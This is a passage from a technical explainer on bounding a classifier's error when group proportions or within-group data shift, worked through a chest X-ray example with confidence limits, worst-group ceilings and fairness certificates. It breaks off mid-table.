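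Suppose the group classifier flags 90% of images from patients over 60 and 20% of the others. If the true share of older patients is q, it flags a fraction

r = 0.90 q + 0.20 (1 − q)

of all images. If it flags 48% of the deployment images, solving for q gives (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 40%. With more groups, there is one such equation for each possible guess. The rates at which the classifier assigns cases from each true group to each guess form its confusion matrix, and the correction inverts this matrix. The result may be impossible. If the classifier flagged only 15% of the images, the formula would give an older share of −7%. A sample can produce such a result by bad luck, but it may also be a sign that the rates of 90% and 20% no longer apply.

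The correction assumes that these rates, the fractions of members and non-members that the group classifier flags, are the same in deployment as in the source data. This holds under subpopulation shift when there are two groups and the group classifier uses only the inputs x, because the distribution of inputs within each group is fixed. With three or more groups, the non-members are themselves a mix of groups, and the fraction of them that the classifier wrongly flags can change with that mix. The full confusion matrix avoids this problem because it keeps a separate rate for every group.

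Using flagged and unflagged images as the two groups would undermine the central assumption, although they can be counted without a correction. The error rate among flagged images can change even if nothing changes within either age band, because the share that comes from older patients depends on the patient mix. That share is three quarters when 40% of patients are over 60, and about 95% when 80% are.

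Inversion also magnifies sampling error. Dividing by 0.70 turns the margin of 4.5 points on the flagged fraction into one of 6.5 points on the older share. If a weak group classifier flagged 55% of members and 45% of non-members, inversion would multiply the margin by ten, to 45 points.

The rates of 90% and 20% come from samples as well. Suppose the hospital measured each on 500 images. The joint bound now needs five Hoeffding limits, each with a failure probability of 1%: two for the network's error rates, one for the flagged fraction and two for the group classifier's rates. The older share is largest when the flagged fraction is at its upper limit and both of the group classifier's rates are at their lower limits, which gives

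(0.528 − 0.132) / (0.832 − 0.132) ≈ 57%.

The margin around the 40% estimate is wide, but it raises the bound only moderately because the error rates of the two bands are fairly close. The estimated deployment error is 11.8% and the bound is 14.4%. Uncertainty about the mix accounts for 1.1 of the 2.6 points between them.

Newer methods get more information from the same data by using the group classifier's scores instead of its yes-or-no guesses. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) sorts the scores into eight bins and estimates how members and non-members are distributed across them. It then computes which values of the group's share are plausible, given both the labelled and the unlabelled sample. The method was developed for classes, such as virus strains that resist an antibody, but it works the same way for groups.

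In simulations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true share about 90% of the time. They were narrower than those of every competing method when the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.86, or when the labelled sample was more than half the size of the unlabelled one. The method requires that the distribution of scores within each group, members and non-members, stay the same, and so far it handles only two classes.

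### Monthly checks

A hospital that recalculates the bound every month has more chances to be wrong. If it used fresh labelled and unlabelled samples each time, and each 95% bound failed 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 46%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the hospital can divide the 5% among the months.

The X-ray example needs less division of the budget because the labelled images stay the same from month to month. Each of the two limits computed from them holds in every month or in none, so each can keep its full third of the budget. Only the last third, for the older band's share, has to be divided among twelve monthly limits. If the hospital observes a share of 80% among 1,000 new images in some month, this division raises the margin on that share from 4.5 to 5.7 points and the bound from 16.2% to 16.3%.

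Fresh labels would loosen the bound more. If the hospital labelled 50 new images per group each month and also divided the failure probability allowed for each error rate by twelve, the margin on each error rate would grow from 20 to 26 points.

A hospital that plans to monitor indefinitely can't divide its budget equally, but it can give each month a smaller part than the last. For instance, month t can receive the fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) of the budget, which is a half in the first month, a sixth in the second and a twelfth in the third. These fractions add up to at most one, however long the monitoring lasts. With these fractions, the margin on the older share in the example would be 6.8 points in month 12 and 8.3 points after ten years.

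Limits that hold at all times at once are called time-uniform. More refined versions let the hospital check after every new case and stop at any point, as long as all the cases come from a population with the same mix. When the mix changes from month to month, each month needs its own limit.

Combining several periods also gives larger samples. Kawano and colleagues cite work at Pinterest, which uses daily random samples to estimate how much content violates its policies and, when violations are rare, pools the data over weeks. The pooled figure is an average over those weeks, so a sudden change takes longer to show up.

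### Several images from one patient

All the limits so far assume independent cases. The CheXpert sample mentioned earlier has about three X-rays per patient, and a network that misreads one film of a patient with an unusual chest may well misread the others. If every patient contributes m images and the correlation between mistakes on the same patient's images is ρ, then n images are worth only about

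n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With three images each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is half as large and the margin is about 1.4 times as wide.

The correlation is rarely known, but if all patients have the same number of images, the hospital can safely apply Hoeffding's inequality with the number of patients as n, treating each patient's average error as one observation between 0 and 1. The number of patients is also the right n for the older band's share, because all of a patient's images usually fall into the same age band, so three images give no more information about the mix than one. With three images per patient in both data sets, the joint bound in the example rises from 16.2% to 17.4%.

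Keeping only one image per patient also makes the cases independent. Sutariya and Petersen did this in a chest X-ray study, keeping an image with the most disease labels for each patient to reduce the risk of labelling errors. But a forecast from such a sample gives an error rate per patient instead of per image, and it describes images with more findings than usual. A hospital that wants the rate per image can keep all the images and bootstrap whole patients instead of single images.

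Another option is a model with a separate term for each patient. *Fairboard* (2026) assessed 18 programs that outline structures in medical scans, using 569 patients, so each patient contributed many results. Its statistical model includes a random intercept, or separate offset, for each patient and each program. A patient whose scan is hard for all the programs then does not count as 18 independent pieces of evidence about an age group.

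### Borrowing information from other groups

When a group has few labelled cases, the error rate measured on them is a noisy estimate of the group's true error rate. *SureMap* (2024) contrasts this estimate with the overall average, which varies much less from sample to sample but is biased for any group whose error rate differs from the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that evaluators often leave small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging is risky for a deployment forecast because the mix inside the merged category can change unnoticed.

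Most current methods compromise between the two extremes. The standard model in survey statistics, which Kawano and colleagues build on, gives a group's own estimate the weight

σ² / (σ² + d),

where d is the sampling variance of that estimate and σ² measures how much the true group rates vary around their predicted values. The rest of the weight goes to the prediction, which in the simplest case is the average over all groups. For example, suppose a classifier gets 12 of 50 cases in a group wrong, or 24%, while the average error is 13% and true group rates typically differ from it by 3 points. The group's own result has a standard error of 6 points and gets a weight of about one fifth, so the combined estimate is about 15%.

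Kawano and colleagues tested such methods on 34 types of task for a language model, with about 27 graded answers per type. Accuracy estimates that used only each type's own answers had a typical error of 8.2 points. Pooling towards the average barely reduced this error. It fell to 5.9 points when the estimates also took into account how hard each question had been for earlier language models and which task types belonged to the same benchmark. A hospital would need similar information about its images, such as a measure of image quality that predicts the network's mistakes.

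Extra information can also make the estimates worse. One popular method predicts the outcome of every case and then uses the labelled cases to correct the average prediction. When the predictions came from a single weak model, the typical error rose to about 10.5 points. A version that uses the data to set how much weight the predictions get avoided this increase. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several estimators on the labelled sample before choosing one, and derive a cross-validation score for the comparison.

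Pooling helps little when there is little information to share. In simulations for *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational tests, groups with three or fewer people had to borrow from similar groups, but the estimate of what to borrow was also based on sparse data. Pulling these groups' estimates towards the overall average worked well, largely because the simulation had placed their true values near it.

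Another approach is to add synthetic test cases for small groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) produced these with a generative model trained on the test data. On tables of personal data such as age and race, this gave more accurate estimates for minority groups than the real test cases alone. The synthetic cases contain no new observations, so the gain depends on the generative model learning patterns from the larger groups that also apply to the small one.

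These methods usually give better estimates, but their intervals can't safely replace the limits in the joint bound. In the language-model test of Kawano and colleagues, 93% to 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, but this is an average over the task types. Pooling lowers the estimate most for a group with an unusually high error rate, so that group's interval can miss the true rate far more often than average. A Clopper–Pearson limit from the group's own 50 cases is much looser, but it holds with the stated probability however unusual the group is.

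## What can be guaranteed when the deployment proportions are unknown?

A developer often has to state an error rate before anyone knows which hospitals will use the program or who their patients will be. Each group's error rate still helps bound the overall error, because under subpopulation shift the overall error is a weighted average of the group error rates.

### The worst group's error as a ceiling

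Let e_max be the largest group-wise error. Every e_g is at most e_max and the deployment proportions add up to one, so

Σ_g q_g e_g ≤ Σ_g q_g e_max = e_max.

No bound smaller than e_max holds for every mix, because the overall error equals e_max when all deployment cases come from the worst group. Even if every group must keep at least a few cases, the worst group's share can be arbitrarily close to 100%, which brings the overall error arbitrarily close to e_max. Yang and colleagues use the same fact to define the goal of training under subpopulation shift as finding the classifier with the lowest worst-group error, since that classifier does best under its least favourable mix.

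The ceiling requires no data from deployment. It holds even if the mix changes every day or the groups can't be counted without labels. In the X-ray example, the ceiling for the two age bands is 16%. If the developer divides the images by disease as well as age, the worst group is older patients with an enlarged heart. The network misses 55% of these cases, so the ceiling rises to 55%.

A finer division can never lower the ceiling, because a group's error is an average of the errors of its parts. But it does protect the hospital against more kinds of change. The 16% ceiling covers only changes in the age mix, while the 55% ceiling also covers a change in the disease rate within an age band. If a developer went to the extreme of treating every test case as its own group, a single mistake would put the ceiling at 100%.

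### Limits on the proportions

The ceiling is of little use to a hospital if the group with the highest error rate is small and will stay small. Suppose a classifier errs on 5%, 10% and 30% of cases in three groups, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the source data. Its source error is 9% and its ceiling is 30%. The table shows how much lower the guaranteed bound is when the hospital can rule out some mixes.

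| What the hospital knows about the mix | Least favourable mix | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0%, 0%, 100% | 30% |
| The third group is never larger than the second | 0%, 50%, 50% | 20% |
| The second group is at most 40% and the third at most 20% | 40%, 40%, 20% | 12% |
| At most 10% of cases move between groups | 50%, 30%, 20% | 11.5% |
| The mix is the same as in the source data | 60%, 30%, 10% | 9% |

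When at most 10% of cases move between groups, the distance bound of Kim and colleagues limits the rise in error to 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points. The error rises by that much if all of these cases move from the first group to the third. The bound stays exact until 60% of cases have moved, when the first group is empty and the error is 24%. Any further cases must come from the second group, and each adds less to the error, which reaches 30% when 90% of cases have moved.

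With caps on the second and third groups, the worst mix again fills the groups with the highest errors first. Raising the third group's cap by one percentage point would raise the bound by 0.25 points, because each extra case replaces one from the group with 5% error. The same change to the second group's cap would raise the bound by only 0.05 points. A hospital that is unsure of both caps should therefore focus on the third group's.

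The same calculation can include other knowledge as long as it is expressed as sums and differences of proportions, as in the second row of the table. Finding the worst mix is then a linear programme, which standard software solves almost instantly even for hundreds of groups.

Caps can also bound the overall error when nobody has tested the classifier on one of the groups. Suppose a new scanner will supply at most 2% of the images, and the two caps above hold for the remaining images. Even if the classifier got every image from the new scanner wrong, the overall error would be at most 0.98 × 12% + 2%, or about 13.8%.

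According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), Giguere and colleagues' training method accepts either exact deployment proportions for the demographic groups or an interval for each proportion. It trains a classifier on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the classifier's unfairness in deployment. If the bound is too high, the method returns no classifier.

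A bound that assumes caps on the groups' shares fails if the real mix exceeds those caps. But each case's group is recorded, so the hospital can check the caps without labels. If it finds that the third group has grown to 25% of cases, it can recompute the bound, which rises from 12% to about 13.3%.

### A certificate within a limited distance

Kang and colleagues gave an early version of such a guarantee in 2022, which they describe as the first fairness certificate for a complete model's predictions. They limit the change in the mix by its Hellinger distance from the source, which for two sets of proportions is

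H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ_g (√p_g − √q_g)² ).

Squaring the Hellinger distance and multiplying out gives H² = 1 − Σ_g √(p_g q_g). The distance is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no group in common. Kang and colleagues define it for whole distributions of inputs and labels, but it reduces to this formula when the data inside each group stay fixed.

Hellinger distance gives more weight than total variation distance to changes in small groups. In the three-group example, moving 10% of all cases from the first group to the third gives a Hellinger distance of 0.104. Moving them from the first group to the second gives 0.077, although the total variation distance is 0.10 both times. The highest error is again about 11.5% among all mixes within a Hellinger distance of 0.104, and about 14.3% among those within 0.2.

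To find this maximum for a limit ρ, one maximises Σ_g q_g e_g over all sets of proportions with

Σ_g √(p_g q_g) ≥ 1 − ρ².

Finding the worst mix is a convex problem because the error is linear in the proportions and any blend of two allowed mixes is also allowed. So if no small change to an allowed mix raises the error, no other allowed mix has a higher error. The size of the classifier doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only its error in each group.

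Kang and colleagues define each group by a sensitive attribute, such as sex, together with the label. They add a fairness constraint by considering only populations in which every attribute value has the same label rates. In such a population, if k_s is the share of people with attribute value s and r_y is the share with label y, the group with both has the share k_s r_y. They want to find out how badly a model trained on skewed data could do in a population without the skew. They chose this setting partly because it allows a classifier to satisfy two common definitions of fairness at once, which is generally impossible when label rates differ.

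The constraint restricts the certificate to populations with equal disease rates across age bands. This excludes a hospital's own patients, because enlarged hearts are about twice as common in the older age band of the X-ray data as in the younger one. With the disease rates calculated earlier, about 9% and 17%, the nearest mix with equal rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.04, so the certificate covers no mix at all if the distance limit is smaller than that. A hospital that wants a bound on its own error can drop the constraint and use the problem above.

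The constraint also makes the problem harder to solve. The error contains the products k_s r_y, so it is linear in either set of shares only while the other is fixed, although the theorem describes the constrained problem as convex. With two attribute values, as in the experiments, a solver can step through the possible values of k_1 and solve an easy problem for each.

The certificate is tight when the error on each group is known exactly, meaning that some allowed mix reaches it. Kang and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on six data sets, including census, criminal justice and law school records. For each setting, they generated 30,000 random mixes that met the constraints and measured the classifier's error on each mix. The highest errors came close to the certificate. These results support the calculation, but every mix was resampled from the same groups, so the test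 can't show whether groups stay the same in real deployments.

They also tried limiting the difference between the shares of the two attribute values. With a limit of 20 percentage points, each share must lie between 40% and 60%. As expected, stricter limits gave lower certificates. The next section covers another certificate, which allows the data inside the groups to change.

Related work has mostly bounded fairness gaps instead of the average error. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much a fairness measure can worsen when the deployment distribution stays within a given range. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) extended certificates from groups to individuals, checking whether similar people get similar predictions. It trained models on data from California and compared its bounds with results from other US states.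 The lower bounds closely followed the worst values observed, and the upper bounds were looser.

In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) keep the group proportions fixed and let the inputs within the groups change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) consider changing proportions in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They define unfairness by how fast a classifier's rate of predictions can change as the mix of protected groups changes, and derive guarantees for a range of mixes. For the error rate, the corresponding speed is the gap between the highest and lowest group errors, which multiplies the distance in the bound of Kim and colleagues.

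### How far the average and the ceiling can part

The simulation by Kim and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that a low average error can be a poor guide to the ceiling. Each simulated case has a binary attribute and a binary label, and their four combinations are the groups. The classifier sees two noisy inputs, one that depends only on the attribute and one only on the label. In the training data, the attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time, so each of the two groups in which they disagree contains only 5% of the cases.

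The classifier is TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tabular data. It compares a new case with the labelled training cases and predicts from a weighted average of their labels. Training cases from the same group received 97% of the weight for a typical case from a large group but only 23% for a typical case from a small group, so the prediction for the small-group case depended mostly on cases from other groups.

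On test data with four equal groups, the network's accuracy was about 66% on average and 31% in the worst group. Its error was therefore about 34% on that data and could be at most about 69% on any other mix of the groups. The design treats the two small groups alike, so the network must have classified about a third of cases correctly in each small group and nearly all cases correctly in the large ones. Its error on the training mix would then be about 8%.

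A developer who tested this network on data resembling the training data would report an error rate of 8%, but the network could be wrong in more than two thirds of cases elsewhere. Even a rough cap on the small groups' share lowers this worst case. If the two groups never make up more than a fifth of the cases, the error is at most about 15%.

### Chance in the worst observed error

The ceiling is exact only when it is computed from the groups' true errors. When the errors are estimated from samples, the group that looks worst often does so by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true error of 10% in each of 20 groups, and the developer tests it on 50 cases per group. The worst observed error will be about 18% on average, and the best will be about 3%. If the developer divided the same 1,000 cases into two groups of 500, the worst observed error would be about 11%. The estimated ceiling is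 much higher with 20 groups only because the developer divided the cases into more groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst, overstate the true differences on average. They showed this mathematically for some of the summaries and by simulation for the others. In the simulations, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups.

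Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't solve the problem. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with the same true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the usual 95% interval for this variance never contained zero. After they subtracted the variance expected from sampling and from the bootstrap itself, the interval contained zero 99.7% of the time.

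The correction also changed a conclusion about a classifier that predicts income from US census records. The classifier's sensitivity seemed to differ across racial and age groups, but after the correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that the sensitivities were equal.

The worst observed error is too high on average, but it is not a guaranteed upper bound, because a small group with a high error rate can have a low observed error by chance. If a group's true error is 30% and the developer tests ten cases from it, the chance of seeing at most one mistake is about 15%. The observed error would then be 10% or less, and the group would not stand out among the others.

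Upper confidence bounds deal with both problems. The developer can compute a 95% upper limit for each group and use the largest as the ceiling. This ceiling is too low only if the limit for the group with the highest true error rate is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the failure probability doesn't need to be split among the groups. For the group with one mistake in ten cases, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 39%, above the true error rate of 30%.

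This guarantee is loose when groups are small. In the example with 20 groups of 50 cases, a group with nine mistakes has a limit of about 29%, almost three times the true error of 10%. With 500 cases per group, the largest limit would typically be about 15%.

Some developers leave small groups out of the comparison to avoid noisy results. The largest error limit among the remaining groups then no longer bounds the error for the whole population. Lum and colleagues also warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. Safer options are to keep the small group with its wide limit, or to assume a maximum for its share of deployment cases and count all of its cases as errors.

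### Groups that are hard for any classifier

A high worst-group error doesn't always mean that a classifier is poor, since even the best possible classifier does worse in some groups than in others. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, with models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Among the 212,140 patients in their data, 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89.

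They measured the models by log loss, a penalty that increases as the probability given to the actual outcome falls. A model that gave every patient the average risk of their age group would have a log loss of about 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. The older group's loss would be more than four times higher, even though the model couldn't distinguish between patients within either group. In the real models, the groups' losses followed their death rates almost exactly and had little to do with how well the models ranked patients within each group.

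To separate the classifier's faults from the difficulty of the group, one can measure excess error:

excess error in group g = e_g − e*_g,

where e*_g is the lowest error that any classifier could reach in that group with the same inputs. Suppose the lowest possible errors in the three-group example are 4%, 3% and 28%. The excess errors are then 1, 7 and 2 points, so a developer has the most to gain by improving the classifier in the second group, even though the third has by far the highest error. Better inputs, such as sharper images or an extra test, may be the only way to help the third group much.

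The lowest possible error is usually unknown, but any competing classifier's error is an upper limit on it. If the first classifier errs on 10% of the second group's cases and another errs on 6%, the first one's excess error there is at least 4 points. Sampling error affects this comparison too. Excess error also loses its meaning when the label helps to define the groups, because a classifier that always predicts a group's label makes no mistakes in that group.

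Excess error can't replace the worst-group error as a guarantee. Patients in the third group still get a wrong result 30% of the time, whether or not another classifier could do better. A hospital that treats mainly such patients needs to know that error rate, while the developer can use the excess error to decide what to improve.

In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, the lowest possible ceiling is about 20%. When the four groups are equal in size, the attribute gives no information about the label, so the best classifier uses only the input that depends on the label. It errs on about 20% of cases in every group. Any other classifier has an average error at least that high over the four groups, so its worst group can't be lower either. TabPFN's ceiling of 69% is about 49 points above this minimum. But the classifier with the lowest ceiling also errs on about 20% of the training mix, compared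 with about 8% for TabPFN, so which is better depends on how far the mix may change.

Training aimed at the worst group is meant to lower the ceiling in this way. On five tabular data sets, Kim and colleagues raised TabPFN's average worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73% by adjusting 0.016% of its parameters. On Massachusetts income data, however, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 77% to 71%. Pfohl and colleagues compared several approaches on five prediction tasks with hospital records and found that, with few exceptions, none outperformed ordinary training on all the data for any group.

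Developers can also change the training data. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, show that the groups don't need equal shares, because many unequal mixes lead to almost the same accuracy. Lowering the ceiling can make other measures worse. Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models, found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Whatever the method, the developer has to measure the new classifier's error on each group with fresh test data before relying on its ceiling.

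### Worse groups at the intersection of attributes

A ceiling computed from one attribute at a time can be too low. Suppose a classifier has the following error rates, and each of the four combinations of age and scanner makes up a quarter of the source data.

| | Fixed scanner | Portable scanner | Both scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to age 60 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Over 60 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| All patients | 10% | 10% | 10% |

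Reporting error by age alone would give 10% for both bands, and reporting it by scanner alone would give 10% for both types, even though the classifier errs on 20% of cases in two of the four combinations of age band and scanner type.

A change of mix can double the overall error without changing the share of any age band or scanner. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and uses the portable scanner for all the younger ones and the fixed scanner for all the older ones. Half of its patients are over 60 and half of its images come from each scanner, as in the source data, but its error is 20% instead of 10%. The central assumption still holds for the four combinations of age band and scanner, but it fails for the age bands because each band now has a different mix of scanners.

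The developer should therefore compute the ceiling from the combinations, but the number of people in each falls quickly as attributes are added. The hospital data of Pfohl and colleagues record six age bands, two sexes and five categories of race and ethnicity, which makes 60 combinations. The 8,189 Black patients would be spread over 12 of these. If a quarter of the patients are in the test set, each of the 12 has about 170 patients on average and, at a death rate of 2%, three or four deaths. That is too few to estimate reliably how often the model misses a death. In the census data, Lum and colleagues found many combinations of race and ten-year age band that contained only one person.

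Published worst-group figures often omit groups defined by combinations of attributes. Kim and colleagues paired one attribute at a time with the label, took the accuracy in the worst of the four resulting groups, and averaged these values over the attributes and data sets to get 73%. Accuracy can therefore be below 73% in the worst group for a single attribute, and lower still in groups defined by two attributes.

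A developer can limit the number of combinations by crossing only attributes whose joint mix is likely to change. For example, if hospitals differ in the ages of the patients they examine with portable scanners, the developer would cross age with scanner type. The developer can leave out an attribute if, within each remaining group, its mix will not change or the classifier's error doesn't depend on it.

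## What happens when the data change inside a group?

The reweighted error uses error rates from the source data, so it is wrong if the classifier does better or worse within a group in deployment. Let e′_g be the error rate that group g has in deployment. Then

deployment error = Σ_g q_g e_g + Σ_g q_g (e′_g − e_g).

The first sum is the reweighted error. The second is the remainder, which is zero under subpopulation shift.

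In the X-ray example, the reweighted error is 14.6% for a hospital where 80% of the images come from patients over 60. If the network errs on 20% of these older patients' images instead of 16%, the remainder is 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 points and the true error is 17.8%. This is higher than the worst-group error of 16%, which was a ceiling for every mix as long as nothing changed within the groups. At this hospital, the ceiling holds only if the remainder is at most 1.4 points. At a hospital that treats only older patients, any increase in their error rate raises the true error above 16%.

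The remainder is an average, so changes in different groups can cancel out. If the two bands were equally large and the error rose 3 points in one and fell 3 points in the other, the overall error would still match the forecast, although one group of patients would be worse off.

### Inputs, labels and disease rates

Suppose the network errs on 12% of older patients' films from fixed X-ray machines and on 24% of those from portable ones. In the source data, a third of older patients' films are portable, so their overall error is 16%. If 60% are portable in deployment, the error for older patients is 19.2% and the hospital's overall error is 17.2%. Only the mix of films has changed, and any given film is as likely to show an enlarged heart as before. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* calls this covariate shift within a group.

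A hospital can often notice such a change without labels, for instance by counting portable films. It can also forecast the effect on error. If the relationship between inputs and labels is fixed, the network's chance of being wrong on a given kind of film is the same as in the source data, and averaging this chance over the deployment films gives the new error. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a similar formula for the harder case where some source labels are also missing. An equivalent version weights each labelled source case by how common its input is in deployment relative to the source data, then divides by the case's chance of being labelled. Two of the paper's assumptions cannot be tested directly from observable data.

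The label can also change while the input stays the same. Radiologists commonly call a heart enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. If a hospital used a stricter cut-off, some films would get a different label, and comparing the images would not reveal the change.

A hospital can partly detect a change in the disease rate. In the example, about 17% of the older patients' images show an enlarged heart. Suppose the rate is 30% at a referral centre, but enlarged and normal hearts each look the same as before. The network's sensitivity then stays at 45% and its specificity at 92%, and its error in this age band rises from 16% to 22%. The share of images it flags also rises, from 14% to 19%, which the hospital can measure without labels. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount if the disease rate stayed at 17% and the specificity fell to about 86%.

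### Two hospitals that look the same without labels

Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of X-rays and the same share of older patients. At the first, the labels follow the same rule as in the source data, and the network's error is 14.6%. At the second, the true label of every X-ray is the opposite of the network's output, so the error is 100%. Without labels, a hospital can compute image statistics, the network's confidence or its agreement with another network, but these depend only on the images and the groups, so they follow the same distribution at both hospitals.

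Any method that computes an upper bound on the error from the source data and unlabelled deployment data receives the same kind of data at both hospitals. If its bound must hold with 95% probability whatever the labels are, the bound must be 100% at least 95% of the time at the second hospital, and therefore just as often at the first. A larger unlabelled sample doesn't help, because it only describes more precisely the images that the two hospitals have in common.

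The second hospital is far-fetched, but a milder version is plausible. Suppose 20% of older patients' films show a heart of borderline size, and the network calls all of these normal. If 20% of the borderline hearts are enlarged at one hospital and 60% at another, the error among older patients is 8 percentage points higher at the second. If older patients make up 80% of the mix, the overall error is 6.4 points higher.

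In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability. They construct two deployments with the same inputs, but in one, a class also occurs among inputs that look unlike its usual members. A method that must cover the class in both deployments has to list it for those inputs often enough to reach the chosen probability, which makes its sets needlessly large in the other deployment. Randomised methods have the same problem.

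With only two possible labels, the minimum average set size is easy to calculate. Suppose each set must include the correct label with 90% probability. If every patient were healthy, "normal" would have to be in at least 90% of the sets, and if every patient were ill, "abnormal" would have to be in at least 90%. The sets are the same in both cases, so they contain at least 1.8 labels on average. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) states this limit for any coverage level.

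Guarantees become possible again under an assumption that links the deployment labels to the source data. Han and colleagues name three such assumptions: covariate shift, label shift, and a limit on how much more common any combination of input and label can become. Each rules out the second hospital, but we can't confirm from the unlabelled data that ruling it out is correct.

### Adding an allowance

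The simplest assumption is that the joint distribution of inputs and labels in each group moves by at most t in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and a mistake by the classifier is an event. Each group's error can therefore rise by at most t, and so can the average:

deployment error ≤ Σ_g q_g e_g + t.

With t = 0.05, the bound for the hospital rises from 14.6% to 19.6%, and the ceiling for an unknown mix rises from 16% to 21%. The distance bound of Kim and colleagues also rises by 5 points. The change of mix adds up to 1.8 points to the source error of 12.8%, and the change inside the groups adds up to 5 more, which again gives 19.6%. If the limits differ between groups, the amount to add is Σ_g q_g t_g. A limit of 0.02 for the younger band and 0.05 for the older one would give a bound of 19.0% for the hospital.

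If the hospital knows only t, it can't use a smaller allowance, because the error rises by the full 5 points if one in twenty cases in each group changes from a kind the network gets right to a kind it gets wrong.

The allowance can be split by cause, because the total variation distance within a group is at most the distance between the old and new input distributions plus the average distance between the old and new label probabilities at a given input. Shihab and Afrin subtract two such penalties from the coverage of their prediction sets. They point out that unlabelled deployment data can't bound either penalty without further structure. This holds even for the input penalty, because X-rays vary so much that we can't tell from finite samples how much two distributions of images overlap.

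Kulynych and Asoodeh show that adding a distance to the source error gives a looser bound than necessary when the error is close to 0 or 1 and more is known about the shift than that distance. One of their examples compares two normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart. Suppose a measurement in some group shifts by this much, and the network's chance of error at each value stays the same. The total variation distance is 0.38, so adding it to a source error of 1% gives a bound of 39%. The exact limit is about 9%, because the size of the shift limits how much more common rare cases can become.

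A limit on ratios uses this fact directly. If no combination of input and label becomes more than B times as common within its group, no group's error can grow by more than a factor of B. With B = 1.3, the reweighted error of 14.6% gives a bound of 19.0%, and an error of 1% gives 1.3%. But this assumption rules out cases that are absent from the source data. If a hospital starts to treat patients with a new implant, for example, these cases become infinitely more common and no finite B is large enough.

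Under covariate shift, unlabelled data can help to set the size of the allowance. *Fairness Transferability* bounds changes in fairness using a separate limit for each group, which it generally assumes to be known. For one fairness measure under covariate shift, the limit is the variance of the ratio between new and old input frequencies. The same argument shows that a group's error can change by at most

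√( e_g (1 − e_g) V_g ),

where V_g is this variance. In the example with portable machines, their films become 1.8 times as common among older patients and the others 0.6 times as common, so V_g is 0.32. The formula allows a change of 21 points, although the error rises by only 3.2. It has to allow for a network whose mistakes are concentrated on portable films far more than this one's are.

In general, the source data and the unlabelled deployment data do not determine t. A developer can use labelled data from earlier years or other hospitals to see how much the data inside groups have changed before, but then has to assume that the next change will be no larger. The hospital can instead start from the error it is willing to accept. If it can accept 18%, and the forecast is 14.6%, t can be as large as 0.034. People who know the patients and machines can then judge whether one case in thirty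 might change for the worse.

Labels from deployment remove the need for an assumption. With 600 randomly chosen and correctly labelled deployment images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit 5 points above the observed error. This is the same margin that t = 0.05 adds, and the limit covers every kind of change up to the time of the audit. Prediction sets can need more labels because Han and colleagues require them to cover each class separately. For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 42 labelled cases of each class before it can do better than including that class in every set. If 17% of images show an enlarged heart, a hospital would have to label about 250 random images to get 42 that show one.

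A labelled audit can also prove that an allowance is too small. Shihab and Afrin compare labelled source and deployment cases within cells chosen in advance, and use any gap between the confidence intervals to calculate a lower limit on their two penalties combined. The largest limit was 0.074 in their tests, in which language models graded answers to different kinds of task. The penalties may be above zero even if an audit finds no gap, because the audit may have been too small or used the wrong cells.

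### A certificate for changing groups

Kang and colleagues extend their certificate to groups that change inside. It has a single limit ρ on the Hellinger distance between the whole source population and the whole deployment population. If h_g is the Hellinger distance within group g, the limit becomes

Σ_g √(p_g q_g) (1 − h_g²) ≥ 1 − ρ².

The limit ρ therefore applies to changes of mix and changes inside groups combined. In the X-ray example, raising the older share of images from 54.9% to 80% alone produces a distance of 0.19. If the hospital sets ρ at 0.20, the data inside each age band can still shift by a distance of about 0.056.

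The certificate then needs an upper limit on each group's error after a change of size h. Kang and colleagues take one from earlier work by Weber and colleagues, which uses only the mean and variance of the classifier's penalty. For an error rate e, it simplifies to

( √e (1 − h²) + √(1 − e) √(1 − (1 − h²)²) )²,

provided that h² is at most 1 − √e. With h = 0.05, the older band's error can rise from 16% to 21.5% and the younger band's from 9% to 13.4%.

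The table compares this limit with the two simpler ones at the deployment mix of 80% older patients. The last column shows the bounds for a classifier with no errors in either band of the source population.

| Assumed limit within each band | Bound for the X-ray network | Bound for an error-free classifier |
|---|---|---|
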